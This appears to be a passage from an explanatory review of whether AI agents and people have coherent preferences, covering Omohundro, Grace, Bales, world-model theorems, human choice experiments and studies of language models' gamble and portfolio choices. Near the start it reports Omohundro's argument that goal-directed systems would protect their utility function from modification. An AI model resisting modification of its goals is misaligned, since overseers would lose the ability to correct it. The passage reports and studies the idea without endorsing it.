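The triviality objection does not apply to Omohundro (2008), who starts from systems that already have goals. He argues that such systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Any irrationality wastes something a system could have used for its goals, so a self-improving system will clarify those goals, represent them as a utility function, and try to act more like the rational agent of economic theory. Almost all such systems would then protect the utility function from modification. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

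In this account the machine corrects itself, but Bales describes a case in which it might not want to. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor can't have all three preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C. It will then pay to swap C for A, even though the first machine prefers C to A. The first machine may still decide that this is better than leaving the cycle in place, but that depends on what trades the successor is likely to meet.

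Grace defends a weaker claim than Omohundro's. She agrees with Shah that any behaviour could be coherent, but replies that the important question is which behaviour is likely. Coherence also depends on the preferences a machine really has. If those preferences conflict, they still conflict when an observer invents a utility function that fits its behaviour.

Her example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. Assistant-Bot might have wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, and merely weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

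Grace identifies three ways in which such a change could come about:

- The agent notices the conflict and revises its own preferences.
- Its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, make it more consistent.
- More coherent agents outcompete it.

Nobody involved needs to have heard of a coherence theorem. Assistant-Bot's owner only has to object to the bill.

This argument requires preferences that exist apart from behaviour, and it isn't obvious that a machine has any. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the street, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually. She admits that it is unclear which parts of a machine's workings should count as preferences, and that the argument may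 not apply to a machine that has none.

Grace also expects that becoming more coherent will usually make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent might inconsistently value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones. If it resolves the inconsistency, it is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of red and blue purchases, or something unrelated such as riding dolphins. Trading at a steady rate wastes less, so the agent gets more of what it already wanted. Grace offers this as a plausible guess about most processes of correction and allows that someone could deliberately build an exception.

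Her argument gives an agent no reason to change odd preferences that are coherent. For example, an agent can coherently value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its owner might still have a reason to change it if he would never trade more than thirteen blue balls for a red one. He would be fitting the agent to his own preferences, and any gain in coherence would be incidental. The distinction matters for commercial systems because a developer could remove every inconsistency that annoys customers and leave the rest.

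### How strong the pressure is

Grace's argument gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions that an agent must meet before it will correct an inconsistency in its preferences. It has to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the problem lies in how many preferences fit together. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent has to treat the loss as a reason to change, though it might instead conclude that a series of trades it liked must have been good. It also has to be able to change its preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

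For example, suppose a cycle in an agent's preferences costs the agent $3 each time a trader exploits it, and this happens once in every 10,000 decisions. The average cost is 0.03 cents per decision. Searching for the cycle could easily cost more, because a thousand options form 499,500 pairs and the agent would have to check many of them.

Human behavior is some evidence that the pressure toward coherence can be weak. Grace notes that people still make the choices Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years in which more coherent rivals could have displaced them. She adds that computers have quickly done things that took human evolution just as long, so the comparison may not apply to artificial agents. Developers can test a model on millions of choices and retrain it within weeks, which nobody can do to a person.

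Bales gives the most detailed case against expecting full coherence. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least roughly comparable to people across a wide range of cognitive work, and divides the argument that it will maximize expected utility into three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of the four conditions is open to a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
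2. AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that AGI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

He rejects all three but keeps part of each. He rejects the first only because continuity has no true money pump, and he accepts the money pumps for the other three conditions. He thinks assuming continuity may still be a reasonable simplification.

His argument against the second premise is the most relevant to real machines. He grants that developers will put enormous effort into making AGI capable, and that this will probably make it less exploitable. But successful institutions can be exploitable too. A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each director's are transitive, just as a model's majority answers can be circular even if every ranking behind them is transitive. Companies with such boards still survive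 in competitive markets, so either they are rarely exploited or voting has advantages that make up for it.

Bales thinks the same could be true of AGI. To exploit a cycle, someone has to know about it, want to use it and have the right goods to trade. Coherence would also give little protection against a determined opponent, because people who exploit others usually rely on lies, threats or better information, which also work on coherent victims. The effort that goes into coherence could instead go into something more useful, such as teaching the system about financial markets. Full expected utility maximization is also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world. Russell and Subramanian made a similar argument about perfect rationality.

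These points count strongly against perfect coherence, but less against rough coherence. Bales himself suggests that AGI might approximate an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations it often encounters or where people could realistically exploit it. His comparison of drawbacks and benefits is also only a plausibility argument, since he has no figures for either.

Bales rejects the third premise because, as Shah argues, any behaviour fits some utility function. To make predictions, we would need to know roughly what AGI will value, perhaps by studying current systems or by arguing that its utility function will be simple. Bales wonders whether that knowledge would be more useful than the expected utility model.

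### Starting from competence

All of these arguments use consistency as a premise for a conclusion about behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start instead from success at tasks. They impose no rationality conditions, which they say current agents don't satisfy, and prove that an agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Their "world model" is a set of approximate probabilities for what happens next after each action in each state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term has many uses and can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator.

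The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The competence assumption is that, for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

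The proof works out the probabilities from the agent's choices between two options. Suppose a drawer opens on 70% of pulls, and a robot always picks the option more likely to succeed. Its goal is either to press a green button and have the drawer open on at most *r* of the next ten pulls, or to press a red button and have it open on more than *r*. When *r* is 6, red succeeds 65% of the time, so the robot presses red. When *r* is 7, green succeeds 62% of the time, so it presses green. An observer who sees only which buttons the robot presses can work out that the drawer opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to 69.4% to 70.4%.

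For a less than perfect agent, if the true probability is *p*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the agent is only guaranteed to do half as well as the best possible agent. The error is at most about 0.09 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and 0.009 if it can handle 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned a lot if it can pursue very long goals. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to the probability. If an event has a probability of 0.001, an agent that handles 101 steps and does at least 90% as well as the best could be off by up to 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability.

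None of this holds for an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead. It needs to know that pulling the drawer works better than pushing it, but not whether pulling works 70% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always makes the best choice.

They also tested a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. The environment was tiny, so this result does not show that the method would work on a language model.

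Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything and agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, *δ* must be below one half. A limit like this is needed because, in the drawer example, a robot that tossed a coin to pick a button would succeed half the time on every question. That is always at least half the best possible rate, yet the robot's choices would contain no information about the drawer.

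Richens and colleagues note that, under Savage's theorem, one can assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that picks every action at random and has learned nothing about the world. Their own theorem, by contrast, implies that a competent agent has learned something true, but not that the agent is coherent. For example, with 100 pulls of the drawer, an agent with a *δ* of 0.2 could press green when *r* is 69, for a 45% chance of success, although red would give it 55%. It could also press red when *r* is 70, for a 46% chance, although green would give it 54%. The two choices fit a single set of probabilities only if the drawer can never open exactly 70 times, but 70 is in fact the most likely number.

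The theorem also does not determine the agent's goals, which come from outside. A robot that repairs or wrecks a machine as instructed can satisfy the assumption perfectly. The theorem does not show what the robot would do without instructions, or whether it prefers one goal to another. Nor does it establish that the agent uses its world model to plan, only that the agent's behavior contains the information in that model.

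### Predictions that experiments can test

No experiment can refute the claim that a machine maximizes some utility function. For example, a model that changes its choice when researchers reverse the order of the gambles might value whichever gamble comes first. So researchers must first decide which differences between options count, and their results show only whether the model is consistent given that decision.

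Once they have done so, the arguments lead to different expectations:

- If training and competition remove inconsistencies that cost something, models should be most consistent in the kinds of choice that their training scored or their users care about, and less so in unfamiliar ones. Uniformly high consistency would suggest a stronger or more general cause.
- If capable systems correct themselves, as Omohundro expects, a model that can recognize a cycle in its own choices should tend to remove it, and more capable models should have fewer cycles. Some researchers expect the opposite, that more intelligent systems will be less coherent.
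- If Bales is right about costs and benefits, highly capable systems should keep some inconsistencies, mainly where exploitation is unlikely or consistency takes a lot of computation.
- If competence requires knowledge of the environment but not coherence, a model could carry out long tasks well and still fail a test of transitivity. Such a failure would not be evidence that it lacks a world model.

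People are the natural comparison for the first three because they have had to live with the consequences of their own inconsistencies, and researchers have spent decades measuring how many of those inconsistencies remain.

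## How consistent people are in experiments

Psychologists and economists have mostly tested people with choices designed to expose one particular inconsistency. Such experiments can show that the inconsistency exists and what triggers it, but not how often people contradict themselves in ordinary life, because the researchers picked choices where contradictions were likely.

### The Allais choices

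In 1953 Maurice Allais published a pair of choices to challenge expected utility theory. In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

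No utility function fits both answers. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of *v*:

- Preferring the certain million means that *v* > 0.89*v* + 0.10, so 0.11*v* > 0.10.
- Preferring the chance of $5 million means that 0.10 > 0.11*v*.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the pattern, because a very cautious person would have a high *v* and take the $1 million option both times. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, derives the same contradiction for $24,000 and $27,000. The contradiction holds however much the chooser values those sums.

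The conflict with independence is easier to see in a table that splits every option into the same three chances.

| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, $1 million option | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, $5 million option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

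Within each choice, both options give the same result in the 89% column. Independence therefore requires the agent to ignore that column, which makes the two choices identical.

Allais put about 20 questions to Leonard Savage over lunch in Paris in 1952, and by Allais's account Savage's answers violated his own theory. Savage later decided that his first reaction to the Allais choices had been an error that a table like this one would have prevented. Allais thought the common answers were reasonable and the independence condition was wrong.

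An experiment in Weber's *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (2007) gives Savage some support, because the pattern disappeared when she displayed the outcomes in split form. A considered preference for certainty should survive a clearer display, so many people probably overlook what the options have in common. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) draws on a study by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko, who pooled earlier experiments and found the pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and some designs reverse it.

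### Cycles in preference

The classic evidence that people violate transitivity comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky designed the five gambles that Song and colleagues later gave to language models. He showed the odds as the black part of a disc, not as numbers, so that people could easily ignore small differences. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles but the better odds when comparing the first and the last. Each of the eight then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions.

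For six of the eight students, the majority choices formed a cycle. One student chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the first gamble, which had the largest prize, over the last only 15% of the time. Another explained that he chose by the prize when the odds were close and by the odds when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

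Tversky found similar cycles when students chose between imaginary college applicants. One student who was shown his own cycles said he must have made a mistake, but he called the rule that would produce them reasonable when he heard it. The cycles depend on how far apart the options are. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern from the preliminary test with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

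These students may still have had transitive preferences, because transitive rankings that change over time can also produce majority cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober test whether people's choice rates could come from such rankings. Song and colleagues later did the same with language models.

The student with the 15% rate took the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, and the third over the fifth 60% of the time. If all his rankings were transitive, at least 30% of them would have to put the first above the third and the third above the fifth, so he should have taken the first over the fifth at least 30% of the time. He did so half that often. But 15% is only three of 20 choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that a person with transitive rankings could stray this far from the limits about a third of the time. Only one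 of Tversky's eight students strayed further than chance would easily explain.

They found the same in other data. Of 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, four violated the limits significantly, and about five would be expected to by chance. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not screened, updating the prizes for inflation and adding two new sets of gambles. Only one student failed the test, on two of the three sets of gambles.

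Regenwetter and colleagues defend transitivity well by showing that Tversky's experiment doesn't prove people have cyclic preferences, but their results don't show that people's preferences are stable. A person who tossed a coin for every pair would also pass their test, since each choice rate would be about 50%. Regenwetter and colleagues also concede that a mixture that includes some intransitive preferences might fit the data.

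### Two ways of asking the same thing

Some inconsistencies appear only when a researcher changes the form of the question. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between paired bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. Later the students put a price on each bet separately. Students who had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

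Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $50, but values the first bet at $8 and the second at $12. If she will trade at those prices, someone can sell her the second bet for $12, swap it for the first, and buy the first back for $8, leaving her with no bet and $4 less than she started with.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to people using different methods to price bets and to choose between them. In their account, people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought one "need not call this behavior irrational", though it is evidence against expected utility as a description of how people decide.

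Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that patrons of a Las Vegas casino showed the same reversals as students. Economists were skeptical, and Grether and Plott (1979) designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted even when the students' answers affected how much money they received.

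A reversal could come from cyclic preferences or from a faulty price. Suppose the woman can also have $10 for certain, which is between her two prices. If she prefers the $10 to the second bet, she overpriced that bet at $12. If she prefers the second bet to $10, $10 to the first bet, and the first bet to the second, her preferences form a cycle. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that reversals come mainly from overpricing bets with a large prize and a small chance of winning. They found that cyclic preferences could not adequately explain the reversals.

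Wording alone can have a large effect. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, people chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second group chose between the same programs, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, while under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first version 72% took the certain option, compared with 22% in the second, according to a textbook from UEN Pressbooks. If the groups were alike, at least half of the people would have switched options when the wording changed.

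### Purchases against a budget

Economists have a more general test, in which they check whether any utility function could explain a whole set of purchases. This test does not depend on tricking people into a particular inconsistency.

Suppose bread costs $1 and cheese costs $2, and a shopper with $10 buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. A week later bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and she spends $10 on 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. Each basket cost $10 when she bought it, but would have cost $8 in the other week. In the first week, she could have bought the second basket and had $2 left over, so her choice reveals a preference for the first basket. By the same reasoning, her choice in the second week reveals the opposite preference. Buying each basket in the other week would have cost her $16 in total instead of $20.

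One test of whether a buyer's choices are consistent is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If her choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes basket A at least as much as basket B, the axiom requires that A cost at least as much as B at the prices she faces when she buys B. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function can explain any finite set of purchases that satisfies the axiom. The converse also holds, provided the buyer always prefers having a little more of something.

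Purchases either satisfy the axiom or violate it, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index (CCEI) that measures how serious the violations are. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the buyer prefers the chosen basket to another only if the other basket would have cost at most *e* times what the buyer spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the purchases satisfy the axiom. In the example, the other basket costs 80% of the budget both times, so the contradiction remains for any *e* above 0.8. At 0.8, the other basket costs exactly the reduced budget and the buyer could be indifferent between the two, so the index is 0.8.

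Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts in 25 rounds, at exchange rates that varied. In every round each account was equally likely to be the one that paid, and at the end a computer picked one round to pay out in euros.

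The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, people with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points above those with low incomes. The gap was 2.6 points between more and less educated people, 2.4 between men and women, and 5.1 between young and old.

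Someone who put every point in the first account would score a perfect 1, but would waste money whenever the second account offered more points for the same budget, because both accounts were equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues checked for such waste by adding a copy of each person's decisions with the accounts swapped and recalculating the index. The average fell to 0.733. The test also doesn't require independence, so a person with a perfect score could still make the usual Allais choices.

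### Noise in professional judgment

People also vary in judgments they make for a living. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, price the same realistic cases independently. The median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their $13,100 average. The company's executives had expected a difference closer to 10%.

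The 55% figure measures differences between underwriters, but one person's judgments of the same case also vary. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average. A statistical model of a person's judgments does not vary this way because it always gives the same output for the same case.

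### Whether inconsistency is a mistake

Some inconsistencies may come from sensible ways of saving effort. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity. Russell and Subramanian's standard for programs is similar. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues use this idea to explain anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first number one considers.

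Suppose a person's first guess is off by 16 units, and each round of thinking halves the error. Each unit of error costs her 1 cent, and each round takes effort she values at 3 cents. The first round saves 8 cents and the second saves 4, but a third would save only 2, so she should stop with an error of 4. If she had started on the other side of the true value, she would have stopped on that side. Her answers from the two starting points would be inconsistent, even though thinking longer would not have been worth the effort.

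Tversky's gambles fit this account fairly well. Neighboring gambles differed in average payoff by 6 to 12 cents, so a student who ignored the odds and took the larger prize lost very little. But a researcher can make almost any bias look efficient by assuming that thinking takes the right amount of effort. The account is more convincing when researchers use it to make a prediction that could fail. Lieder and his colleagues predicted, for example, that people would adjust less from an anchor when taking time was heavily penalized and more when errors were, and their experiments supported this.

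The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to coherence as the standard and would instead judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it. He notes that a change of wording can carry information. For example, a doctor who mentions the survival rate instead of the death rate may be hinting that the operation is a good idea, so a patient who responds to the wording isn't necessarily confused. Gigerenzer, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig have also argued that there is little evidence that incoherent people end up poorer, sicker or less happy.

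The Dutch data are some evidence against that last claim. Choi and colleagues found that, among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those whose finances were handled by someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the efficiency index had 15% to 19% more wealth. Controlling for past income barely changed the result. But this is a correlation, and people who pay close attention may both score higher and save more. If so, making someone's choices more consistent would not necessarily make them richer.

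## People and language models facing the same choices

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, economists began giving language models the same budget tests as people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The pairs of goods in the four versions of the task were two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

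GPT-3.5 scored higher than the people on the efficiency index in all four versions. Its scores hardly changed when Chen and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, or told it to decide as a young child or an elderly person. Its tastes also varied much less across the 100 runs than the people's tastes varied from person to person, as one would expect from a single model.

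As in the Dutch experiment, an agent can get a perfect score by following a crude rule, such as always spending 50 points on each good. The test also uses only two goods, so it cannot detect an agent whose only fault is a cycle of three or more purchases in which no two contradict each other. Such cycles can occur only with three or more goods.

GPT-3.5's scores fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as the number of points 1 unit would cost, instead of the number of units 1 point would buy. The budgets were the same, so an agent that spent half its points on each good would have bought the same baskets under either wording. GPT-3.5 therefore wasn't simply splitting its points evenly.

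GPT-3.5 may have responded to the size of the numbers rather than to what they meant. An agent that does this can look consistent under one wording and inconsistent under another without changing its rule. Suppose an agent always spends 80 of its 100 points on the good with the larger number beside it. Under the original wording, the larger number marks the cheaper good, and the agent's purchases are consistent. Under the new wording, it marks the more expensive good. If meat costs 0.5 points and tomatoes cost 1, the agent buys 40 units of meat and 80 of tomatoes. If the prices are swapped, it buys 80 of meat and 40 of tomatoes. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 80 points, so the agent's efficiency index is 0.8. This is only one possible explanation, and GPT-3.5's scores also fell when it had to pick from 11 ready-made baskets.

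### Gambles

Later researchers made such changes of presentation their main subject. Ge and colleagues, whose 20 models and 360 people appeared in the first section, used three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
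| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The researchers presented each pair of options both as gains and as losses, and in both orders. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They asked the models for a choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

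The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlations with that agent were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational models, and 0.14 for people. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42 with people's choices.

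These figures do not rank coherence, because even a perfectly coherent agent can differ from the payoff maximizer. One example is a moderately risk-averse agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.0003*x*), where *x* is the number of dollars it gains (or loses, if negative). Its utility for $3,500 is 0.65, while an 80% chance of $5,000 has an expected utility of 0.62, so it takes the certain $3,500, unlike the payoff maximizer. The two make the same choices on the other five questions with stated odds, but their correlation across all six, three about gains and three about losses, is only 0.71.

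A more risk-averse agent might also take the 34% chance of $96. Its correlation would be 0.45, about what a conversational model might show, and its choices would still fit a single utility function. The comparison is rough because the published correlations also cover the questions with past payoffs. The human figure probably reflects the choice of gambles, and it likewise does not show whether people are coherent.

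The scores show that the reasoning models mostly choose by average payoff. That would suit a company that makes thousands of small bets, but it could be a poor way to choose for a person who needs $3,500 for rent.

### Order and losses

Choices that change with the order of the options are better evidence of incoherence, because order should make no difference to an agent that cares only about the payoffs, whatever its attitude to risk. Reversing the order hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but changed those of the conversational models a lot. People were much closer to the reasoning models in how little the order affected them.

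However, Ge and colleagues measured consistency for the crowd as a whole rather than for each person. If some people favor the first option and others favor the last, their biases cancel out, and the crowd looks more consistent than any person in it. A single model's bias toward one position is not offset in this way.

Random variation also lowers a single model's consistency score more than the crowd's. If 360 people each tossed a coin, about half would choose A in either order, and the crowd would get a nearly perfect score. A single model choosing at random ten times in each order would score about 0.82, because the share of A would differ between the two sets by about 0.18 on average. This probably explains little of the gap, because the conversational models were more decisive than the crowd and asking 50 times instead of ten made little difference to the results.

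People also seemed more consistent than conversational models when gains became losses, but this is weaker evidence about coherence than it appears. Ge and colleagues count an agent as consistent if it switches options when they turn gains into losses, as a payoff maximizer would. On the second pair, someone who takes the certain $3,500 but gambles to avoid a certain loss of $3,500 gets a perfect score, while the moderately risk-averse agent prefers certainty both times and gets 0. But a certain gain and a certain loss are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one, so an agent can be coherent whether or not it switches.

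Ge and colleagues also fitted formulas that separate an agent's attitude to risk from the noise in its choices. In their main version, people's attitude to risk was close to that of most models, and people differed from the models mainly in how noisy their choices were, especially about losses. In another version, which fitted the data about as well, people were extremely risk-averse, so the fits don't show which description is right. Some of the noise may also be differences in preferences between people.

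The size of the gap between people's and models' choices depends on whether they learn about a gamble from stated odds or from past payoffs. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated odds with lists of past payoffs, the leading models all moved away from the payoff maximizer and toward the human answers. The conversational models moved much further than the reasoning models. People moved the other way, choosing more like the payoff maximizer.

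### Training and scale

The clearest evidence about what separates conversational models from reasoning models comes from comparing both versions of the same model. Ge and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, and in all three cases the reasoning version was far closer to the payoff maximizer. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is probably the key difference.

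Olmo could also be examined after each stage of its later training. The difference was already present after the first stage, in which the model learns from worked examples, and the reinforcement learning that followed had no systematic effect. The conversational Olmo was built from the reasoning version after that first stage. Its own training on examples seems to have moved it away from the payoff maximizer, so a model can lose some of this tendency as well as gain it.

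These comparisons don't establish whether the training changed the model's preferences or only gave it a habit of calculating average payoffs. A reasoning model that works out 0.8 × $5,000 before it answers can compare the two averages, and the larger one is an obvious choice. Most conversational models, however, were closest to the payoff maximizer when they gave a one-sentence explanation, and asking for a mathematical one often made them less like it. But the prompt asked for both a choice and an explanation, so the models may have chosen first and justified the choice afterward. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two.

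Older models show a different trend. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models from four developers 16 questions from psychology experiments, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. For each developer they compared an older model with a large and a small version of a newer one. One of their preference questions, from Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts:

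- You have been given $1,000. Choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain $500.
- You have been given $2,000. Choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500.

In both parts, the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000, and the certain option leaves you with $1,500. Most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second, which no utility function over final amounts allows. This switch from gains to losses leaves the outcomes unchanged, unlike Ge and colleagues' switch.

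Newer and larger models answered preference questions more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Newer and larger models also made fewer errors on belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

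Bini and colleagues suggest that the first trend, toward human-like preferences, comes partly from training on human feedback, which fits a model to people's preferences, and the second from more data and computation, but they did not test either idea. The large models they tested predate reasoning models, so their results don't conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models choose less like people than conversational ones do. The trend toward human-like preferences may have been a feature of conversational models. Ge and colleagues also found that larger models were generally both more human-like and closer to the payoff maximizer.

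Memorization could explain both of the trends that Bini and colleagues found. The questions are decades old and widely discussed, and the literature includes the correct answers to the belief questions and what most people chose on the preference questions. A model that has memorized more of this literature could therefore answer belief questions more accurately and preference questions more like a human, without any change in how it decides.

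Some evidence suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. Bini and colleagues also had models forecast a random series from its past values. Smaller models expected the series to be more persistent than it was, as people do, while larger ones were closer to the truth. In a task with stock price charts, the larger models invested more like people, putting more into stocks with visually striking charts. Models can't easily answer questions about a new chart or series from memory. But half of the 12 models could not process graphs, so these results cover fewer models.

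Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the famous ones without copying them, to make it less likely that models would recognize them. But their first pair is one of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions with both prizes divided by 25, so a model might well recognize it.

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models by telling them to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This made their answers only modestly more rational on both kinds of question. Adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

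### Labels, positions and irrelevant options

A language model can rank options sensibly and still give too much weight to where they appear. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models that do not reason before answering to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies). The models had to answer with a single token, "A" or "B". The study had no human sample, so it shows how orderly the models' choices are but not whether people would do better.

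The method uses the scores that a model gives every possible next token, which software turns into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, if "A" leads "B" by 1 point, the model picks "A" over "B" 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, 95% of the time. Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is exactly a random utility model, with the score as the fixed value and temperature as the size of the noise. They could read the scores directly for the seven models whose internal workings are public, and they estimated the probabilities for the other five, mostly from repeated answers.

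Every model favored portfolios that had both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. When two comparisons implied a ranking of three portfolios, the third comparison matched that ranking at least 95% of the time for 11 of the models and 86% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. On this test, a model scores 1 if it picks "A" and "B" equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, but GPT-4o scored 0.01 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.00. All but one of the models whose workings are public favored the first option.

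Buchanan and Foster point out that favoring one of two identical portfolios costs nothing. The bias could cost money if the portfolios differ slightly. Suppose the first position adds 3 points to an option's score, and portfolios X, Y and Z differ by much less than that. If the model chooses between X and Y, then Y and Z, then Z and X, with the options presented in that order, it will usually pick X, Y and Z in turn. These choices form a cycle, which a trader who controlled the order might be able to exploit.

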